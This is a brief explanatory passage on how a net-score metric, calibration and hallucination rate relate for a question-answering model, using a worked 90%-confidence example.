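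Under the net score, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model with a 90% chance of being right on every question should therefore answer them all. If it also states 90% confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines the questions it gets wrong. Testing its calibration would require recording its confidence in each answer.
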